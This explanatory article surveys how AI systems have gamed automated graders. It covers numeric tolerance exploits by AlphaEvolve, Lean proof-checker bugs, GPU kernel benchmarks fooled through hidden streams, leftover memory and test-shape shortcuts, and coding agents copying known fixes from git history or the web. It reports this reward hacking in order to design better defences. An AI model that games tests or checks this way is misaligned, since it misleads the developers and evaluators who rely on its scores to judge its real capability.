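Another grader failed because it joined plotted points with straight lines. The problem was to find the fewest triangles that a graph, a set of nodes with edges connecting some of them, can contain for a given density of edges. The answer is a curve. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the grader plotted each one as a point, joined neighbouring points and measured the area under the lines, with a smaller area scoring better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two correct points can pass below it, through combinations of edge and triangle density that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve chose its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

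To fix this, Georgiev and colleagues used the facts that the curve never falls and that its slope is never more than 3. From each point, the new grader drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve can't rise above any of these lines, so the measured area could be too large but never too small. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer. The researchers had noticed the false score because it beat the best possible score, which a mathematician had already worked out. On an unsolved problem, they would have had no known best score to compare it with, and they could have mistaken the false score for a discovery.

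Neither exploit needed rounding, since both graders had replaced a continuous curve with a limited number of points. Other graders in the project had rules to prevent exploits of rounding. In one problem, the goal was to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders may meet only at a great distance, where numerical errors can grow, so the grader counted only contacts inside a cube 100 units wide. Another grader rejected any arrangement in which three points lay almost in a line, because rounding could put the middle point on the wrong side of the line through the other two. That rule also excludes some valid arrangements, but accepting a false record would be worse.

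A system can also adapt to a tolerance harmlessly. In a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve, which had the scoring code, placed its blocks inside the limit by exactly twice the tolerance. The resulting stack was valid and almost as long as the best possible one.

### Exact numbers and guaranteed bounds

A tolerance is safe if someone has proved how small the error needs to be. AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions so that all touch it and none overlap. The previous record was 592. The computed positions had tiny overlaps, but these totalled less than about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For a problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any error below 10⁻⁸ and left the corresponding proof to future work. They count some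 of the results as improvements on known bounds, although they describe these as only high-precision candidates.

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. A grader that stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers would reject 1.4142136 as the square root of 2, because its square isn't exactly 2. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point grader, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. The amount of computation grows quickly with exact fractions, since squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits. Many numbers, including the square root of 2, can't be written as fractions. To check exactly whether points lay on lines, the researchers had to keep the points on a whole-number grid and give the lines fractional slopes. This excluded some arrangements that don't fit on any such grid.

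Interval arithmetic produces a range guaranteed to contain the exact answer, rather than the answer itself. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With two decimal places, a third lies between 0.33 and 0.34, so three times a third lies between 0.99 and 1.02. This proves that the result is more than 0.9, but not whether it is at least 1. The range tends to widen during a long calculation. Subtracting a third from itself gives a range from −0.01 to 0.01 unless the program recognises that both are the same number.

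Georgiev and colleagues applied the same caution to a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84. They could guarantee a volume of at least 1.81 by counting only the small cells that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This is still larger than their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

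Guaranteed bounds on rounding error are harder to get for neural networks. Jia and Rinard note that the bounds must cover exactly how a network runs, so switching to a faster method can invalidate them. Verifying a limit of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing unless someone has shown that the error is smaller than the difference. Jia and Rinard's most practical suggestion is to restrict the network to coarse values. If every exact output is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always less than 0.005, rounding the computed output to the nearest multiple of 0.01 restores the exact answer. The network has to work well with these coarse values, and in 2020 researchers had studied such networks much less than ordinary ones.

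### What a proof checker has to trust

A machine-checked proof can use the definition of the square root of 2 instead of its digits. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes an argument in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows. For one of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions, Georgiev and colleagues had one AI system write a proof and another translate it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard to translate, so they checked it by hand. Lean has since been used for much larger proofs, including a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in 2026.

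Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. The proof checker then correctly accepts a proof of a different statement. An evaluator can prevent this by supplying the formal statement and rejecting any answer that changes it.

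The checker can also be wrong. In Lean, a small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) makes the final decision on each proof. Other programmers have written independent kernels, and Lean (2026) explains that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single one would catch. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's kernel and an independent one called nanoda.

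Lean's kernel did not check part of a certain kind of definition, so a program written to exploit the gap could make it accept any statement. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, and the fault was in the kernel's code, not in the mathematical theory behind it. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, nanoda, an independent checker, did not have the same bug. Kumar's proof exploited a separate bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, but less well against someone who studies both the kernel and the checker.

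Proofs written in good faith are very unlikely to run into this bug, because the part of Lean that handles ordinary code catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

The risk is greater when an AI system writes the whole file and earns a reward if the checker accepts it. *Comparator*, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, blocks only some of these faults. According to the Lean (2026) notes on that release, it was unaffected by a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found earlier in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because that bug works only if the deceptive program runs in the same process as the kernel. However, Comparator accepted proofs that used Kumar's bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof”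 of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a very short fake proof of the theorem appear checked. The developers fixed it in the next version.

People reported all three bugs, and none involved a model cheating to raise its score. But Hulin's case shows that a model can help find the kind of fault that would make such cheating possible. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a wager on whether a flawed proof of an important result will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. According to the post, a flawed proof that did both would be a sign of serious misalignment in the model and of an urgent need to make Lean more secure.

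A correct proof about a program covers only the layers it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test that ran large numbers of unusual inputs through a data-compression program with a Lean proof of correctness. The inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The proof had assumed that this code was correct.

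## Measured speed: how GPU benchmarks have been fooled

A proof of correctness doesn't show how long a program takes to run, and some programs are written for their speed. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do thousands of small calculations at once, so developers use them to train and run neural networks. The small programs that run on GPUs, called kernels, are hard to make fast, but a fast kernel saves money every time it runs, so several companies have used AI systems to write them.

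*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 tasks that measure how well language models write fast GPU code. In each task, the model receives working code in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, and must write a faster replacement. The evaluation harness runs both versions on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs match within a tolerance. It then times both versions and divides the original's time by the replacement's to get the speedup. If the original takes 2 milliseconds and the replacement takes 1, the speedup is 2. A developer can use that number directly as a reward in training.

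A GPU benchmark's measured speed is meaningful only if the timer covers all of the kernel's work and the kernel itself produced the output. AI-written kernels have violated each of these conditions.

### A clock that stops too early

Most functions finish their work before they return. A call to the GPU looks the same to the programmer, but the main processor only queues the work and moves on to the next line while the GPU is still busy. This usually helps, because the processor can prepare the next job in the meantime. But a timer that stops when the call returns measures only the time taken to queue the work.

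Suppose the handover takes 10 microseconds and the calculation takes 2 milliseconds (2,000 microseconds). If the PyTorch version also takes 2 milliseconds and the harness times it properly, the new kernel appears to be 200 times faster, although it is no faster.

The usual fix is synchronisation, which means waiting for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. KernelBench's harness put start and end markers in the GPU's queue and measured the time between them. But a GPU can have several queues, called streams, that run side by side, and the end marker waited only for work in its own stream. If a kernel moved its calculation to another stream, the GPU reached the end marker almost at once. However, the harness waited for every stream before comparing the outputs, so the answer was correct by then.

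Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *CUDA-L1*, which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. In their first version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8 percent) used extra streams in this way, and the measured overall speedup was 18. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop it, so they made the end marker wait for every stream that the kernel had created. In their final results, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42.

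Another exploit kept its calculation out of the measured time without using an extra stream. The kernel returned an object that looked like a finished output but did the calculation only when something read its values. The correctness check was the first to read them, after the timer had stopped. Users on GitHub spotted the exploit, and the fix was to require an ordinary output, already stored in memory, before stopping the timer.

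*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from NVIDIA's tests in which a kernel used a feature that records a series of GPU jobs and replays them. One of the software libraries involved had no information about which stream was being recorded, so the recording came out empty. The calculation ran once, during the recording, and left a correct answer in memory. The harness then timed replays that did nothing. Each library may have worked as its developers expected, and the leak was in the connection between them.

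Timings can also be wrong when no model is exploiting anything. Arellano measured a reference kernel at 16.4 microseconds in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, then compiled and timed a new one. During compilation, the operating system moved the program to a different processor core, whose fast local memory held none of the data needed to launch kernels. The new kernel took 23.6 microseconds, which made it look 44 percent slower than the reference. After ten warm-up runs, it took 18.5 microseconds, about 13 percent slower than the reference. Keeping the program on one core removed nearly all of the error.

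Very short tasks have a similar problem, because starting a kernel takes time no matter how little work the kernel does. In the first version of KernelBench, one task ran for 0.013 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, so the score partly measured startup time. The developers later enlarged the task until it took about 7 milliseconds.

### Answers the kernel did not compute

That change was part of Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision that also lists the most common kinds of reward hacking its developers had seen. One is the stream exploit, and another depends on reused memory. A newly assigned block of memory can still hold data from its previous use, even though programs treat it as blank. If the harness has just run the PyTorch version, the block may contain the correct answer. In that case, a kernel that does nothing passes the correctness check and runs in almost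 no time. Lin and colleagues' harness prepares the reference answers separately and runs each kernel in its own process, which should prevent the kernel from accessing the answers.

A memory fault also caused the best-known embarrassment in this field. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used a language model and simulated evolution to improve kernels. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Within days Sakana issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that leaves an old answer in place would fit that description,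 although the quoted part of the correction doesn't give that detail.

Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input configurations. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), NVIDIA researchers used Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison, but screened it first. For each of 59 problems, they chose the fastest kernel marked correct, excluding any that gamed the test or only called PyTorch. They did not rerun the kernels, so their comparison still relies on Sakana's timings.

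Li and colleagues found kernels that avoided computation by storing each answer under the memory address of its input. When a different input later arrived at the same address, the kernel returned the old answer. This usually failed the correctness check, but a few old answers were close enough to the correct ones to fall within the tolerance. Lin and colleagues now give the kernel a fresh copy of the input at a new address on every timed run. Other kernels in Li and colleagues' experiments shrank the task, for instance by processing a smaller batch of data than specified.

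The rest of the Stanford list has little to do with leaks. GPU makers supply libraries of tuned kernels, which PyTorch itself relies on. A model asked to write a new kernel can call one of these instead, which gives a correct answer and an accurate time without the model writing the kernel. Some models also wrote a kernel and then never used it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced more elaborate decoys during training. It computed the result with the existing library, then passed it through a custom kernel that only copied it, or added zeros and multiplied by ones. Calling a library is reward hacking here because the designers wanted to know whether the model could write the kernel, though someone who just wants a faster program might not mind.

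### A memory request the chip could not meet

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a single failure unusually fully. The company's AI agent combined several steps of a neural network into one kernel for AMD's MI300X chip, and the harness reported a 104.89x speedup.

On this chip, a group of cooperating threads can use at most 65,536 bytes of fast shared memory. The agent's main array needed exactly that much, and two small extra arrays raised the total to 65,792 bytes, 256 over the limit. The runtime, the software that launches kernels, was a version from AMD's ROCm 6 series, and it launched the kernel even though a programmer would expect it to refuse. When the kernel used the extra arrays, it read and wrote memory that held arbitrary leftover values, and it returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

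The garbage passed the correctness check because the correct values were typically much smaller than the error the check allowed. The task's last step, softmax, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. With 16,384 fractions, the average is about 0.00006. The harness allowed an error of 0.001, roughly 16 times that average, so almost any list of very small numbers would have passed.

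Wafer's staff caught it because the speed looked wrong. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion operations. Doing that in 0.020 milliseconds would take 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, far more than the chip can manage at that precision. But the kernel passed again when they retested it with all their existing defences. It crashed only on ROCm 7, which checks the size of the request before launch and rejects it.

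Wafer moved its future tests to ROCm 7 and added a check that works on the older version. The harness runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This kernel fails because the contents of leftover memory change between runs. The check would still pass a kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time. It can also fail a correct kernel whose parallel parts finish in different orders across runs, because the order of addition affects rounding.

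Nothing in Wafer's account suggests that the agent exceeded the limit on purpose, but in training the reward would still have reinforced the mistake.

### Wins that disappear on new inputs

A kernel can do real work and be timed accurately, yet still be useless outside the test. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, point out that the standard test uses only inputs between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The harness reported a 374-fold speedup.

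This kernel did the calculation properly for inputs of any other size, so a held-out check that varied only the size would have passed it. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the size fixed and tested each kernel on the original inputs, those inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and those inputs with their signs reversed. Most of the kernels that failed did so on the inputs with reversed signs.

With these hidden tests and one other change, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the other change and isn't evidence of cheating. That change was to turn on a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA chips with little loss of accuracy. KernelBench had left it off, so a model could seem to beat PyTorch just by using the faster mode. On the middle level of difficulty, turning the setting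 on for PyTorch cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. On the simplest tasks, where shortcuts are easiest, the hidden tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17. GPT-5.5 also made real gains in a lower-precision format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, with an average speedup of 1.63 on the middle level.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) tested whether speed gains carried over when the configuration of a task changed, such as its size or a mathematical parameter. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for an Apple chip, on 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model saw the best kernel so far and its measured speeds, and proposed a new one, which replaced the old one if it scored higher. The harness then tested the final kernel once on a configuration not used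 in the search. Of 53 kernels that had gained at least 5 percent on the visible configurations, 16 (30 percent) failed to carry the gain over to the new one.

On one cryptographic task, one parameter was 2 in every visible test. Opus wrote a fast code path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for all other values. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on the visible tests, but only 0.90 times as fast when the parameter was 3. The task description required code that works for any value and prohibited fixing values in advance. The kernel complied with the wording because it read the parameter at run time and then chose a path.

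The 16 failures had different causes:

| Cause | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Tuned for the visible configurations, correct but not faster on the new one | 9 |
| Wrong answers on the new configuration | 2 |
| Method suited only to the visible data or sizes | 3 |
| Genuine improvement, but the hardware was already at its limit on the new configuration | 2 |

So the 30 percent figure is not a rate of cheating. At least two of the 16 kernels were legitimate, and the figure misses some others that were tuned to the test. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and in four runs the models wrote special code paths for it, so those kernels counted as successes. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, all four special code paths disappeared. In one of them, the speedup on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

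Gallego also calculates how far a score can drift from the truth when a search keeps reusing the same tests. Suppose the harness gives the model *k* bits of feedback about *N* test configurations, and scores can vary over a range *B*. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

B × √[((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N]

If the model learns only whether each new kernel beat the last, ten rounds give it ten bits of information. With three configurations and 95 percent confidence, the possible error is 1.33*B*, which is larger than the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing the possible error to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the model sees the exact speeds. The formula assumes randomly drawn configurations and doesn't show that any particular score is wrong, but it does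 show why a few visible tests can't validate the winner of a search and why one test outside the search is so useful.

Another 2026 paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, reports a much higher figure. Across three models and five kinds of agent, 73.8 percent of KernelBench optimisations improved the visible score without improving results on held-out tasks. The problem also grew with more optimisation, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent benefit on a second benchmark and sometimes made things worse. These percentages count every visible gain that failed to transfer, whatever the reason, so they probably include harmless cases like the two that Gallego set aside.

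Reward hacking can decrease as agents are optimised further. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies a similar test to a line of agents that rewrote their own supporting software and were selected using tasks other than KernelBench. Later agents in the line reward-hacked KernelBench problems less often, although the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

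### Defences, and the honest kernels they catch

A GPU's hardware sets a minimum time for any calculation. The Stanford developers give the example of an H100 multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds and can happen at the same time. Any kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds therefore deserves a close look.

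A kernel that beats the calculated limit may still be legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. PyTorch's version does the full multiplication, including all the zeros. Li and colleagues' model instead multiplied each row of the second matrix by one number, which gives the same result, and its kernel was 64 times faster. At the size in the Stanford example, this shortcut would need to read one matrix and write another, about 67 million bytes in total. An H100 can do that in 0.020 milliseconds, about seven times faster than the "limit" for the full multiplication. Unlike GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, the shortcut is valid for every input, but speed alone doesn't distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues treat a result beyond the limit as a reason to review both the kernel and their calculation of the limit.

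Some benchmark tasks are themselves flawed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 of KernelBench's tasks for problems such as outputs that barely changed with the input. One type of task averaged the outputs of a softmax, which always add up to 1, so the average is the same for any input. A kernel that just returns that constant is correct, but the evaluator learns almost nothing from it about the model's skill.

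Static checkers read the code without running it. They can search for forbidden library calls, or trace whether the program ever reaches the new kernel. UK Government BEIS's version of *KernelBench* runs such a check by default and requires each kernel to pass five trials with different random inputs. But in the developers' discussion of KernelBench's own checker, *Static Kernel Code Checker*, one contributor asked for the checks to be optional, because the harder tasks may be impractical without any PyTorch operations. Gallego found that a simple text search caught every kernel that explicitly tested for a visible configuration. But it could not catch a kernel that ran at a third of the original speed on the new configuration because a shared routine used too much of the chip's fastest memory, or one that gave wrong answers because a large constant was off by five.

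KernelBench's maintainers also test the harness itself by running a set of kernels that imitate known exploits through the scoring code, which should either fail them or flag their speed. These tests keep old exploits from working again when someone edits the harness, but they don't cover exploits that nobody has found yet.

Many evaluators now add a language model as a judge. In NVIDIA's tests, a combination of automatic checks and a judge flagged 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added fixed rules, physical limits and a judge to live programming competitions (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*). The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45 percent of 141,800 before the change to 0.37 percent of 40,998 after it. Some of that fall may reflect changes in who was competing or how, and neither count includes undetected hacks. They also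 turn the judge's most confident findings into fixed rules, which are cheaper to run and easier to inspect.

Judges can both miss exploits and flag legitimate kernels. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after stricter tests, and both models flagged the same six. Human reviewers found that four of the six were exploiting the test, though they had passed the hidden tests. The other two were ordinary kernels written for data of a fixed size, which is standard practice among CUDA programmers. To address the four exploits, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and generated new kernels.

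Gallego counted some kernels tuned to particular data sizes as gaming because the task descriptions required general code, while Zhang and colleagues accept such kernels. A company that always runs the same model on data of the same size may want the kernel that Gallego would reject. An evaluator can't fairly call either kind of kernel a hack without saying which kind the task requires.

Lin and colleagues ban extra streams altogether, although honest programmers can use them to do several things at once. They accept this restriction because the large calculations in their benchmark seldom gain much from extra streams. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids the need for a ban by putting each kernel into the software that companies use to run language models. A separate process then measures how long a user would wait for the model's words. Work on any stream delays the words, so hiding work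 on an extra stream doesn't shorten the measured time. But the kernel accounts for only part of that wait, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

An honest programmer may also be flagged for reward hacking without a useful explanation. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a blog post by a participant in METR's kernel-writing challenge, describes adding a standard tuning option to a kernel that gave correct answers. The automatic review called the code legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking. But the next line of the output said that reward hacking had been detected, and the entry was barred from the leaderboard.

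## Test results written by the program under test

In most coding tasks, an AI agent has to fix a bug or add a feature, and its score depends on whether the project's tests pass afterwards, not on speed. The evaluation harness receives a report of the test results, not direct evidence of how the program behaves.

A program called a test runner produces the report. It reads its settings, loads the test files and the agent's code, and calls that code with chosen inputs. Each test compares the result with the expected one. The runner then prints a line for each test and exits with a number that indicates whether anything failed. The harness turns the printed lines or the number into a score. "The tests passed" is an abstraction over all these steps, and it holds only if the agent's work can't alter the settings, the test files, the runner or the report.

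On many benchmarks, the program under test can write its own test results because the test runner works on the same machine that the agent has just been modifying. Moving the tests to another machine may not prevent this, since the agent's code often runs in the same process as the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) calls a widely used test runner "leaky" because it both runs the model's code and loads other files that the model supplied. The paper compares this runner with a stricter evaluator that runs only the solution, without the test runner, and checks its output against the expected answer as plain text. The stricter evaluator blocked the three known exploits in the study.

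### What SWE-bench believed

SWE-bench, a widely cited coding benchmark, gives an agent a description of a real problem in a public software project. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. The harness applies the patch in a container and runs the tests there. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to explain a trust boundary, the line between what the evaluator controls and what a submission can influence.

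Before running the tests, the SWE-bench harness restores the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug, so an agent can't pass by weakening those tests. But it leaves any new files the agent added. The test runner automatically loads certain settings files, which can change how it reports results. An agent could add such a file to turn failures into passes without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues built a demonstration that passed almost every task.

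The failure came from trusting a report written inside the container that also held the agent's patch. The harness restored the right files, and the runner loaded its settings as designed. Using a fresh container made no difference, because the harness brought the patch into it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a comment in the harness's own code warns that a patch can print lines that look like passes. The harness catches these only when the test command also ends with an error.

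Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks, had a coding agent repair the flaws, and then attacked the benchmarks again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but new ones still worked on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. The researchers conclude that repairing the code "cannot move the trust boundary back into place" when the design has misplaced it.

### Poolside's weekend jump

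An accurate test report can also mislead. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, was training its Laguna M.1 model by reinforcement learning when the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64 percent. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. SWE-Bench Pro is a newer benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified, and its scores had mattered more since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement. Laguna's scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way, though, so the staff suspected reward hacking. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes what the staff found.

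Benchmarks of this kind take a project whose developers have already fixed a bug and use Git, the software that stores most projects' histories, to restore its files to their state before the fix. Restoring the files leaves the later history in place, so the task's environment still contained the developers' fix. The agent searched the history, found the fix and copied it.

The designers had assumed that a project restored to an earlier version contains nothing from later versions. The copied solution worked, so the test report was accurate, and even a perfectly secure grader would have accepted it. The only error was in treating the score as a measure of how well the model could fix bugs by itself.

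Poolside removed the later history from the environments and worked with the benchmark's makers on a permanent fix. The agents then looked for the project on GitHub, where its developers publish it. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness downloaded software from there and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code. When GitHub was blocked, agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which host software for programmers to install, though some of these searches failed. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

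An audit by the coding company Cursor suggests that the project's history was the less used of the two main routes. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of attempts and in the project's history in 9 percent. When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Some of that fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the web. The restriction also left open package registries, which Adams and colleagues had already seen agents search for solutions.

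An agent can also learn from its environment that a solution exists. In one case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that a fix existed and started looking for it.

Adams and colleagues doubt that benchmark design alone can solve this while agents have internet access. It can also be unclear which searches count as cheating. In a task about reconstructing a graphics program, their agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly, as programmers ordinarily do with solutions to related problems.

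### Honest work first

Poolside noticed its problem because a score jumped, but to catch an exploit in a single run, an evaluator needs to know when exploits tend to happen. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examines 456 trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did during one attempt at a task. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory and found reward hacking in 314 of them (69 percent). Some agents tried more than one independent exploit, so the paper counts 419 episodes, including failed attempts.

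The researchers deliberately built a collection of exploits, some of which people had asked the agents to attempt, so the 69 percent figure does not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary runs. They also needed complete records. Two benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, supplied about 31,500 public runs but only 73 of the trajectories. The other 383 came from checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, run on their own tasks. Terminal-Bench's review of new tasks includes runs by a "cheating agent", which probably helps explain the high share.

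Zheng and colleagues found that the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run's steps, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents often explored the environment and did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The difference between the medians doesn't measure how long a typical exploit takes, because failed attempts count towards only the first median.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that neither a scan at the start nor a check of the final answer will catch such an exploit. A scan at the start is still useful because the weaknesses are usually there before the agent begins. Their scanner, which reads only the task's files, found between 77 and 100 percent of the complete exploit routes on the three benchmarks when they combined five scans. But a scan can't show whether a particular agent will use a weakness.

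A check that examines only an agent's final output can miss how the agent produced it. In one Terminal-Bench task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that compared the records. Another downloaded the hidden answers from the benchmark's public repository and converted them to the required format. Both runs earned full reward, and nothing in the second agent's final file showed where the answers had come from.

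An evaluator therefore needs evidence from the middle of the run, and the agent's transcript may not be enough. When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the transcript and the result, it correctly identified whether the agent had reward-hacked only 36 percent of the time. BenchShield also uses records from the surrounding software that show, for example, which files reached the grader and where the score came from. In a separate test on 144 runs, it declined to decide 18 and was right on 96 percent of the rest. Adams and colleagues, by contrast, found language-model judges "highly effective" when they told the judges which specific kinds of reward hack to look for.

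### Grading on a clean machine

The most common structural remedy is to separate the agent from the grader. In Terminal-Bench 3, the harness waits for the agent to finish, copies the requested output files to a fresh container, and runs the tests there. Any tools the agent replaced and programs it left running stay behind on the agent's machine. The tests and expected answers never have to be on that machine.

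Zheng and colleagues worked out which exploits in their collection this separation would have prevented. They examined four kinds of weakness: hidden material that agents could read, trusted files they could change, undeclared files they could pass to the grader, and scores they could write themselves. For each kind, separation would have removed the exploit routes in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks. It would not have fixed graders that treat a crash as a pass, or tests that accept a wrong answer, because those faults lie in how the grader interprets what it receives.

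Separation also helps much less against an agent that can read the grader's code. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked strong models to cheat on Terminal-Bench tasks. For one model, separation alone cut the rate of successful cheating by more than half when the model couldn't see the grader's code, but hardly changed the rate when the model could. The grader still has to open or run whatever the agent submits, so a model that has read the grader's code can tailor its submission to that code.

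In one Lean task from Zheng and colleagues' collection, the agent had to prove a theorem, and the grader rebuilt the whole project from scratch on a clean machine. But the submitted files included a setting that switched off the kernel's check, so an invalid proof passed. The grader's designers had assumed that a clean rebuild would restore the checker, but part of the checker's configuration came from the submission. Zheng and colleagues argue that banning this one setting would treat only a symptom, and that the harness should control everything that crosses from the agent's side to the grader's.

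Houlamy and colleagues go further with SplitBench, which separates running the code from judging the result. In one DeepSWE task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that it can pick out every second letter of a word. SplitBench runs the agent's version in a fresh container with the input "abcdef" and sends back the output. A separate program, which the agent's code can't reach, holds the expected answer, "ace", and compares the two. A submission that takes over the test container can still send back any output, but reporting that the tests passed has no effect, because the separate program accepts only "ace".

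AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed.

Houlamy and colleagues then asked a strong model to pass the converted tasks without solving them. The model could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 completed attempts, and none of the other 42 passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. This is good evidence for the design, but SplitBench depends on the container being secure, and the instructions told the model not to try to escape it.

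Thirty-three of the 42 passes exploited weak tests inherited from the original benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens, or pieces of text, in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed. In three other cases, the submission produced the expected outputs without the code the task required. SplitBench could not detect this because it receives only the returned values.

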